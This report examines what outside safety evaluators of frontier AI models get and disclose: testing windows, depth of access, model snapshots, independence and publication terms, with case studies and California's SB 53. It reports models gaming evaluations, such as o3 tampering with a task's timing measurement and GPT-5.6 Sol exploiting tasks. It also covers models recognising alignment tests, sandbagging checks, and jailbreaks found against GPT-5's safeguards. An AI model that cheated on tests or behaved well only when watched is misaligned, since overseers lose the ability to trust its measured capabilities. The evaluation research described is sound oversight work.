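# Disclosing the conditions of outside AI safety assessments: access, timing, independence and limits on publication

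## Why the conditions of an outside safety test matter

An outside safety assessment is a test or review of an AI model by an organisation separate from the company that built it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, often let such organisations examine a model before its public release. These evaluators look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and for signs that the model deceives the people who run it. Developers then cite the findings as evidence of safety, usually in a system card, their public document describing a model and its tests. Lawmakers in the United States and regulators in the European Union have also begun to rely on such assessments.

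The conditions of a safety test affect what readers can conclude from its findings. Suppose two teams each report finding no dangerous ability in a model. One team had six weeks and a version without safeguards, while the other had four days and only a chat window. Readers can't tell how the two tests differed unless someone publishes those conditions.

### Who the evaluators are and where their results appear

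METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests how much a model can do on its own. It is funded by donations and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 LessWrong post. Apollo Research tests models for deception and scheming. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, builds tools for examining how models behave. Conrad Stosz of Transluce is the first-named author of AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for their own work.

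Two government bodies do similar testing: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists all of these organisations except Transluce among the testers of OpenAI's GPT-5. It is part of a comparison of company safety practices by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit.

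The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how a round of testing can go. Testers start with automated tests, in which the model either answers questions and is graded by another model, or must find a hidden item on a target computer. These tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, testers spend another week or two on hand-built attempts to draw the ability out, with some "red teaming", in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour. The deepest tier can take several weeks and can include experiments measuring how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary internet search. Time before a release is so short that the institute writes its protocols and drafts its reports before it receives the model.

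Some of what developers call outside testing takes a different form. OpenAI counts three kinds of work as outside testing: independent evaluations, reviews of its own methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on tasks from their field. A review of methods can be valuable, but the reviewer may never use the model.

Results reach the public mainly through evaluators' own reports and through system cards, which developers write. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* appears beside a list of METR's evaluation reports. The list marks those produced in partnership with the developer, such as the September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5. The Future of Life Institute found that METR published its full report on GPT-5, while OpenAI had the final say over which excerpts went into the system card. Google DeepMind did not name the outside testers of Gemini 2.5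 Pro, and its own staff wrote up the results.

Some evaluators now think that a test just before public release comes too late, because companies use their strongest models internally first. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). One response is the embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work, and much of its discussion of contract terms also applies to ordinary model tests.

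### The facts a reader needs

The *access window* is the period between the first and last dates on which the evaluator could use the model. A short window limits which methods evaluators can use and how often they can repeat them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. The dates also matter, because a window that closes just before launch leaves the developer little time to act on any problems the evaluator finds.

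*Depth of access* is how much of the model the evaluator could use. With black-box access, testers type queries and read the answers, sometimes together with the model's written reasoning. They may also get a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets testers train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives them access to all of the internal computations. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, pointed out in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that the right depth depends on the question, since inputs and outputs may be enough to check a system for unlawful discrimination, but assessing the damage a malicious user could do may require much more.

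One of Apollo's tests shows what deeper access can add. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might cause OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge, then checked whether it would fail on purpose. The model answered correctly. But Apollo could also read its reasoning, and found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, against none in comparison samples (OpenAI, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, 2026). A tester who saw just the answers would have reported only the reassuring result. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, because a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until its release.

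The *snapshot* is the saved version of the model that the evaluator tested. Developers keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so the tested version may differ from the released one. Starting earlier gives evaluators more time, but it also means they test an older snapshot. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model, but says that how to define "similar enough" is an open scientific question. For GPT-5, OpenAI partly addressed the problem by giving testers both early versions and the final launch candidates.

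*Assessment constraints* are limits that the developer places on methods, scope, time, information or disclosure. Some are easy to overlook, such as a cap on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When AISI raised a model's token limit in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI rightly concludes from this that a score obtained under such a cap is a lower bound on what the model can do. Evaluators' own budgets also limit testing. One evaluator told Axios that responsibly testing whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

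*Independence* is the degree to which an evaluator's methods, findings, funding and staff interests are free from the developer's control. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers for their time. METR relies on donations, but companies give it model access and free tokens, and an evaluator would lose most of its work without access. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Readers will differ on how much these ties matter, but they need to know about them to judge.

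*Publication terms* settle who decides what the public sees. Three arrangements are easy to confuse:

- Under a *comment period*, the developer reads a draft and may point out errors or ask for changes. The evaluator decides what to do about them.
- Under a *redaction right*, the developer may remove specified kinds of information. The report still appears.
- Under a *publication veto*, the developer may stop the report from appearing at all.

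An unlimited right to redact can amount to a veto, because the developer could remove every finding. The value of the right therefore depends on what the developer may remove. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed allowing redaction of security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive and third-party confidential material, but not of findings that are merely unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues would add a redaction statement, in which the evaluator tells readers whether the removed material bears on the conclusions. They also describe an "exit clause", a weaker form of veto that lets the developer block the findings but still requires the parties to disclose the purpose and dates of the work.

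Published reports have often left out the conditions of the test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described their context, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. Reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The sample mixes developers' own documents with outside reports and predates most current practice, and the scores measure openness, not quality.

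### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them for a real model. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have some dangerous capability, so each model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before any test. Suppose also that the test never gives a false alarm, so all 800 safe models get a clean result. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is the number of dangerous models with a clean result, divided by the total number of models with a clean result.

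A test that catches the capability 90% of the time misses 20 of the 200 dangerous models, while one that catches it 40% of the time misses 120. If the developer commissions three independent tests of the weaker kind for each model and publishes one clean result if it gets any, it will lack a clean result for a dangerous model only when all three tests catch the capability. That happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or in about 13 of the 200 cases. The developer can publish a clean report for the other 187.

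| What lies behind the published clean result | Dangerous models that still get it | Calculation | Chance of danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test that catches 90% | 20 | 20 ÷ (20 + 800) | 2.4% |
| One test that catches 40% | 120 | 120 ÷ (120 + 800) | 13% |
| Three tests that catch 40%, one clean result chosen | 187.2 | 187.2 ÷ (187.2 + 800) | 19% |
| Three tests that catch 40%, all published and all clean | 43.2 | 43.2 ÷ (43.2 + 800) | 5.1% |

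In the third case, the reader learns almost nothing, even though every line of the published report may be accurate. The fourth case uses the same three weak tests but is far more reassuring, because nobody picked among the results.

These situations call for different disclosures. The access window, depth of access and test budget help a reader tell a 90% test from a 40% one. They don't reveal selection, because each of the three teams could describe its own conditions fully and honestly without knowing that the others existed. To detect selection, the reader needs a count of all the assessments the developer commissioned, including unpublished ones, and the terms on which each could be published. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes the same difficulty with social media companies: when a platform publishes a successful measure against hate speech, outsiders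 cannot know whether earlier attempts failed.

The exit clause would help a lot with this problem. If the public knew that three assessments had taken place and that the developer had blocked two of the reports, the one clean report it published would no longer be reassuring. If assessments never raised false alarms and the developer blocked only bad news, a blocked report would prove that the danger was real.

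A developer's veto over publication does harm even when there is only one test. A test that catches 40% of dangerous models will catch 80 of the 200. In those 80 cases the developer knows of the danger, while the public, which never heard of the test, still puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%.

Real tests are not independent, because they share blind spots. If three tests always agreed, the developer would gain nothing by choosing among them, and the figure would fall back to 13%. Real tests also produce false alarms. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 suggested that it could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out successes that the model had achieved by exploiting the test. So a developer may have an honest reason to dispute a draft or ask for another run, and comment periods exist to allow this.

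### The argument for disclosure

The conditions of an outside safety test matter because developers use the results to persuade others that a model is safe enough to release. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists confirming safety claims as one purpose of third-party assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK and US institutes have also found problems that developers fixed before release. A test used only to find and fix faults can do that in private, so the case for disclosure is strongest when the developer cites the test.

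The case for disclosure also depends on the conditions making a real difference to how much a result proves. The token budgets and Apollo's reading of GPT-5.5's reasoning are good evidence that they do. Nobody knows whether a given test catches 40% of dangers or 90%, so the conditions cannot yield a figure like those in the table, and AISI itself considers the science too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe. But disclosure still lets a reader rank results and spot the very weak ones, which is much better than treating all clean results as equal.

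The case for disclosure also depends on readers being unable to work out the conditions for themselves. Generally they can't. Brundage and colleagues, in their survey of practice up to December 2025, found that evaluators usually work under one-off confidential contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. If readers assumed the worst of every report that left out its conditions, developers that had offered good conditions would have a reason to disclose them. But readers can make that assumption only if they know that a test took place and if disclosure is common enough for its absence to stand out. The low scores that Staufer and colleagues recorded suggest that disclosure was not that common.

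Finally, developers know the conditions of an assessment and have an interest in readers interpreting its results generously. They can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on private information. Charnock and colleagues warn that when reviews happen only at developers' discretion, developers may be more willing to commission one when they expect good results. This can happen without bad faith, since a busy company has many reasons to put off an awkward review. Developers' published safety policies don't rule out interference either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave all 12 companies it examined a score of zero on committing to let outsiders write their reports independently and without suppression. Evaluators who hope for future work also have reasons to be tactful, so it matters that they are free to publish the conditions themselves.

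If all this holds, the conditions of any test that a developer cites should be public unless publication would do more harm than good. Most of the serious disagreement is about that exception.

### The reasons for secrecy, and how far they reach

Some of the material evaluators handle is dangerous. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain detailed questions and correct answers about making one, and a full account of how testers broke through a model's safeguards would show others how to do it. Evaluators also have reason to keep their questions private because a model that has trained on them will pass regardless of its real abilities. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that developers need to protect their systems and evaluators need to protect their tests.

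Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Even grey-box access can let a tester work out a model's size and aspects of its design, and information about training data may expose methods that competitors would copy. A description of particular safeguards, and of how the company tests them, could also show attackers what to target, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges. It adds that developers may be reluctant to publish test results that make their safeguards look inadequate. That reluctance is understandable, but it isn't a reason for the public to accept nondisclosure.

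Finally, the conditions matter because outside testing has been largely voluntary, and a developer that dislikes the terms can decline. Redaction rights and exit clauses exist partly to keep developers willing to take part.

Nearly all of these reasons concern content: test questions, attack methods, model design and specific weaknesses. The testing window, depth of access, model version tested, testers' independence and publication terms are conditions, and the reasons need to be checked separately to see whether they apply to these.

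Disclosing the conditions of a test reveals almost no dangerous information. Knowing that testers had ten working days and no access to the model's reasoning, for example, does not help anyone make a pathogen. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department, makes much the same distinction. It recommends that evaluators publish the model version and settings, the limits of the test and any conflicts of interest, but withhold hazardous datasets, attack techniques and test questions that could leak into training. Evaluators who withhold a dataset should still describe how they built and checked it. An exact list of the attacks that testers had no time to try is a borderline case, because it would interest an attacker. Testers can instead state that time ran out before they finished testing the safeguards, which tells readers most of what matters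 and gives attackers very little.

Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason for withholding details, because dates can reveal a company's plans. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) places evaluation timelines, and even the developer's name, at the most restricted of its six levels when a model is not yet public. Staff discuss such work only by codename. This is a good reason to delay disclosure until launch, but most of that reason is gone once the model is on sale. Models that a company uses only internally are harder to handle because they have no launch date, and a rougher description, such as the month instead of exact days, may be the best available. Payment can be handled in a similar way, since readers need to know whether the developer paid the evaluator, and whether the payment depended on the outcome, more than they need to know the amount.

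Disclosing that a tester could retrain the model through a controlled interface does not reveal a security flaw. Naming a small organisation while it has deep access to an unreleased model might make it a target, but publishing after the access ends removes most of this risk.

Developers may refuse access if they must disclose a test's conditions, just as they may if they must disclose its findings. A company may prefer no outside test to a public statement that it allowed only three days and typed queries. That would be a loss, because even the weak test in the example alerts the developer to 80 of the 200 dangerous models. But keeping the conditions secret can also do harm. A reader who mistakes the 40% test for the 90% one puts the chance of danger at 2.4% when the evidence supports 13%, and would have been safer with no published result. A sensible compromise is to make disclosure depend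 on how the developer uses the test. A developer that wants private advice could keep the findings private and disclose only the test's purpose and dates, though Charnock and colleagues caution that even this limited notice can create a false sense of security. A developer that cites the findings to reassure the public would have to publish the conditions along with them.

It is uncertain how many developers would refuse outside tests rather than disclose their conditions. Some evidence suggests this fear is exaggerated. In a voluntary survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai all disclosed how much access their outside testers had received and on what terms those testers could publish.

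## How long outside testers had before release, and what was disclosed

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a small team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) test early versions of the model. The team, which later became METR, also tested Anthropic's Claude. It checked whether the models could gain resources on their own and evade human oversight. In an early account of the work, Beth Barnes described ARC as partnering with the companies "as a third-party evaluator".

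Some people took METR's tests of GPT-4 and Claude to mean that it was an auditor. METR corrected them in a 2024 post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which describes the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of the work, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the decision to release. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

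OpenAI was open from the start about the limits on ARC's access. It wrote in GPT-4's system card that ARC used several early versions of the model but could not train them further, and never had the version released to the public. The released model could handle longer texts and solve problems better, and OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the early versions' weaknesses. It concluded that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own further training. But OpenAI did not state how long ARC or any other outside tester had the model, only that it began recruiting experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch.

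### The access times that are public

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the access times that developers and evaluators had published up to April 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research, and Chen spot-checked and corrected it. Some errors remain, such as a remark about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that is credited to "Stein et al." but was made by Charnock and colleagues. The figures for three OpenAI releases match those in OpenAI's o3 system card (2025), its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. The Future of Life Institute (2025) gives the same date as Chen for when AISI, the UK government's institute, began testing Claude Sonnet 4.5.

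| Release | Outside tester | Disclosed time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google, February 2024) | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" | Chen, quoting Google's technical report |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, February 2025) | METR | 7 days, with an earlier snapshot | Chen, quoting the system card |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | OpenAI; Chen, quoting METR |
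| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic, September 2025) | AISI | Access began 7 days before launch | Future of Life Institute; Chen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI, November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | Chen, quoting the system card |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Chen, quoting the system card |

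Chen warns that the list may not represent the industry, because it leaves out every release for which nobody published a duration. It is hard to tell which way this skews the average. A developer that allowed only three days has a reason not to disclose it, which would make the true average shorter. But some collaborations run for months and have no clear start and end to report, which would make it longer.

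The tested snapshots may also differ from the released models. Chen points out that testers who get access seven days before launch may have less than seven days to test. AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025, and Anthropic launched it the following Monday, so AISI had at most five working days to test the model and report its findings.

People also count the same testing window differently. OpenAI and METR disagree by almost a week about how long the o3 window was. METR says its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, but it sent OpenAI a preliminary report only ten days after first getting access. Outside experts worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but the model launched on 13 May, so more than a third of this nominally pre-release effort took place after release. A single number of days is therefore a poor disclosure. Readers need the dates when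 testers received each snapshot, when the developer received the results, and when the model was released.

### What METR had for o3 and GPT-5

METR had about the same amount of time with o3 as with GPT-5, yet it could conclude much more about GPT-5.

METR tested earlier snapshots of o3 and the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI shared a subset of its internal test results and helped METR interpret them. METR estimated each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For o3, this was about an hour and a half. METR also detected cheating in roughly 1% of o3's attempts. In one test, where the task was to make a computation run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by replacing the function that measured the time.

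The cheating raised the question of whether o3 was also hiding its capabilities, which evaluators call sandbagging. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but cautioned that sandbagging might not show up there and that detecting it reliably would probably require reading the model's internal reasoning.

For GPT-5, OpenAI let METR see the model's reasoning in some of the tests. METR ran an automated monitor over 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, although staff who read some of the reasoning saw that the model sometimes identified the situation as a test. OpenAI also supplied all the key background information that METR requested, much of it through an "assurance checklist" of questions about facts that could make METR's results misleading. METR asked, for instance, whether training had suppressed any relevant abilities or put pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning,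 and whether OpenAI had evidence that contradicted METR's findings. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident in its measurements.

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, significantly mislead researchers about its abilities, or survive and copy itself outside human control. METR was much more confident than in its earlier pre-release evaluations, which it attributed to background information from OpenAI. It had about three weeks in each case, so disclosing only the length of access would not have revealed this difference.

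The checklist's weakness is that it relies on OpenAI's word. METR used a similar checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and stated that it had not independently verified the answers. Such answers are still useful, because a company takes a risk when it gives false answers to a named outsider in writing. But they aren't test results, and readers need to know which of an evaluator's conclusions depend on them.

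OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators who test a model before release, under a non-disclosure agreement, need the company's approval to publish. OpenAI's account of METR's work on o3 does not mention publication terms. For GPT-5, METR disclosed OpenAI's review in a note on independence. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the removed material in a comment on LessWrong: details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. He added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. This is a good redaction statement, but few readers of the report would think to look for the full list in a comment thread.

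METR explained the legal position most clearly for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the draft for confidential material but would not seek to approve conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI therefore had something close to a veto over publication, though it used this power only as a limited right to redact. Readers have to trust that it will continue to do so, and METR told them not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR (2026) repeated the warning seven months later in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had much better access than in the GPT-4 pilot, but it still did not have the independence of an auditor.

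### Missing names and missing dates

No one has named the outside testers who had the longest access periods reported in 2025. Google DeepMind gave at least one outside evaluator of Gemini 2.5 Pro between three and five weeks of continuous access, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's longest period for GPT-5 was the shortest of the three, at between two and three weeks.

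The figures for Google DeepMind and xAI are hard to use because they give only the longest access that any evaluator had, so the others may have had far less. They also rest partly or wholly on the companies' own survey answers. Neither company named its testers, so nobody can ask them whether the figures are right or what they did with the time. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 are better evidence than an unknown tester's five weeks, because METR published what it did. For Meta's Llama 4, the institute found no mention of outside testing before release.

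Disclosures that name the outside evaluator do not always say when it had access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final snapshot, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning, far more than it had for GPT-4. Its report lists this access but does not state when it began or ended.

Without the dates, readers can't tell whether a lack of time caused the problems in METR's evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. When METR counted the cheating as failure, it estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours. When it counted the cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust, and relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.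 With more time, METR might have been able to repair the tasks that the model exploited.

Developers have tended to disclose little about outside tests in their own documents. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute found that outside evaluations took up 2 of 122 pages in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, about 5 of 31 pages for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and half a page of 17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Page counts are a crude measure, but half a page leaves little room for dates, depth of access and publication terms as well as the findings.

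### Tests by government institutes

Government testers have worked to similar deadlines. In system card passages that Chen quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that AISI had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 at "fairly short notice" and with a "very rapid turnaround". AISI looked for signs of misalignment, such as attempts at self-preservation, and for signs that the model detected that it was being tested. It also changed features of the test environments to see which affected the model's behaviour.

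Later testing periods were also short. AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and its US counterpart, CAISI, had a week, including at least two or three days of red-teaming. For Claude Opus 4.6, AISI had three working days. AISI's automated tests alone take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, so that would be enough time for some of them and very little else.

AISI's work on GPT-5 was part of a longer collaboration. OpenAI didn't say how long this work or CAISI's lasted, but it disclosed that AISI could use prototype versions of its safeguards and see information that ordinary attackers lack: the design of the monitoring system, the policy on biological content, and the reasoning of the AI models that check GPT-5's answers. With this access, AISI found several jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. One got past every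 layer of protection. OpenAI said it was patching the flaw, and that anyone developing such an attack in practice would have set off many alarms and eventually lost their account.

This inside information can partly make up for a short testing window, because testers don't have to spend days working out how the safeguards operate. If testers who have it still fail to break a safeguard, that is also stronger evidence that people without it would fail.

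### What a short window prevents

Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests. Apollo Research faced this constraint with Claude Opus 4.6, receiving a first snapshot on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, before Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. To its credit, Anthropic published that decision in the system card, which was more informative than a table of results from Apollo's older tests would have been, though less reassuring.

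Testers can also have less capacity to test than the length of their access suggests. Researchers told Axios in July 2026 that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that the connection accepts a limited number of queries. They said they reach the limit quickly and cannot run large evaluations before the release.

Reruns are the next thing to go. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how easily a test can need repeating:

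- On 4 November 2025, METR received an early snapshot.
- On 7 November, it received another, and on 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat this one as final.
- On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
- On 14 November, METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR repeated its main tests, but it had only two days between the warning and the preliminary report. If its access had ended after a week, it would have unknowingly published numbers from a faulty setup.

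Evaluators also need time to read transcripts, the records of what the model did in each run. In the same evaluation, METR's automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and staff confirmed 14 after reading all 27. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. To look for sandbagging, METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, compared with 789 for GPT-5, and described its evidence as weak. METR does not attribute this to the shorter testing window, but the window probably contributed.

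Finally, the results may come too late to change the release. METR finished testing o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, on 9 September 2024, three days before launch. It sent OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before launch. FAR.AI, another outside tester, spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5's safeguards and found several partial weaknesses. OpenAI said it was working on some of them and would strengthen the system after deployment. A few days may be enough to adjust a filter, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again.

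METR said that if it had found a significant risk in GPT-5, the best time to act would already have passed when it first received access, because the dangers it was studying could arise from OpenAI's internal use of the model or from theft of the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests of GPT-5 ended after it had deployed the model widely inside the company. xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai both said that outside tests of their models ended before wide internal deployment. To solve the problem METR described, testers would have had to start before OpenAI's staff began relying on GPT-5, and an extra two weeks before the public launch would not have been enough. This is one argument for the embedded assessments that METR began in March 2026.

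### Whether companies act on the findings

Even an early finding is useful only if the developer responds to it. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for public evidence of such responses. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety policies.

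They then applied stricter criteria for significant risk, which 179 findings met. For each, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

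A company that fixed a flaw without announcing it, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded, so the 86% figure does not show that companies ignored most of the risks. OpenAI's statement that it was patching AISI's jailbreak is the kind of public, attributed response the study counted, but companies have no general duty to make such statements. The reports also include academic work, which can be done without any arrangement with the developer, so the figure can't show how often developers act on tests before release, or whether longer testing windows would help. Casper also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues that argues for deeper access, so the two works are not independent.

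The study does provide good evidence for the narrower conclusion that, in most cases, the public cannot tell whether an outside finding changed anything. Developers could fix this with little effort by publishing the date they received each serious finding and what they did about it, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

### The case for short windows

Charnock and colleagues set out several reasons developers have for keeping testing windows short. One is that models keep changing. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but if testers start that long before release, the version they study may differ too much from the model the public gets.

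Developers can reduce this problem by giving testers an early snapshot to prepare with and then keeping some time for the final one. OpenAI did this with GPT-5. METR received its first snapshot on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release on 7 August, although it is unclear whether METR's access lasted throughout. Chen considers this the longest documented window among recent models.

Leaks of dangerous or secret information are another concern. A 2026 report from RUSI, a British defence think tank, gives this worry some support. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the report found that the security of evaluators' access varies enormously between companies and countries, with no common framework. But shortening testers' access is a weak defence, since someone can steal information in a day. Charnock and colleagues suggest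 better defences, such as accounts that expire automatically and interfaces that let testers study a model while it stays on the developer's servers.

Outside testing can also delay a launch, and engineers have to set up access and answer questions, often during the busiest weeks before a release. A dedicated contact person and standard terms would reduce this work, but not the commercial cost of waiting. A delay is easier to justify for a major new model than for a minor update. METR treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a small step beyond GPT-5, so it could build on its earlier analysis, and two weeks was more reasonable than it would have been for a substantially new model.

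Developers can also argue that outsiders don't need long because the company has already done most of the testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) presents outside assessments as a complement to internal ones. That is reasonable if outsiders can check the internal work, but OpenAI shared only some of its internal o3 results with METR. The argument also leaves developers in charge of the terms of outside testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public sees. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He regards short testing windows as one result.

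## California's transparency law and other United States rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires the largest AI developers to disclose some information about outside evaluators whenever they release a frontier model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The disclosure requirement is a single line in a list, but a much stronger version in the July 2025 bill would have required publishing how much access evaluators got, whether they were independent, and what limits developers had placed on them.

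### Who must report, and when

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These definitions are narrower than ordinary usage because they exclude a company that builds an equally capable model with less computing power.

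Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. They may put all of this in a system card. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

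Because of the revenue threshold, a smaller company with an equally powerful model has no duty to mention outside evaluators. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups had an interest in weakening the bill, but they were right to object to this gap. They pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build influential and risky models.

The timing rule leaves another gap. A developer "deploys" a model only when it makes it available to third parties, and giving it to someone mainly for evaluation does not count. A company can therefore use a model internally for months before it has to publish a report. In the meantime, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential and exempt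 from the state's public records law. METR's concern about GPT-5 was that the dangers it was studying could arise before release. During that period, the law gives the public neither a report nor the summaries.

### The line about outside evaluators

A large frontier developer's report must include a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The act doesn't define "extent" or "third-party evaluator", so a government institute, a paid contractor and a professor who spent a few hours testing the model could all qualify.

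The line also doesn't specify what the evaluators must have been involved in. It follows two items about assessments the developer carried out under its own safety framework, and the Assembly committee that reviewed the bill took it to refer to those assessments. On that reading, a developer need not mention an outside test it treats as separate from its framework.

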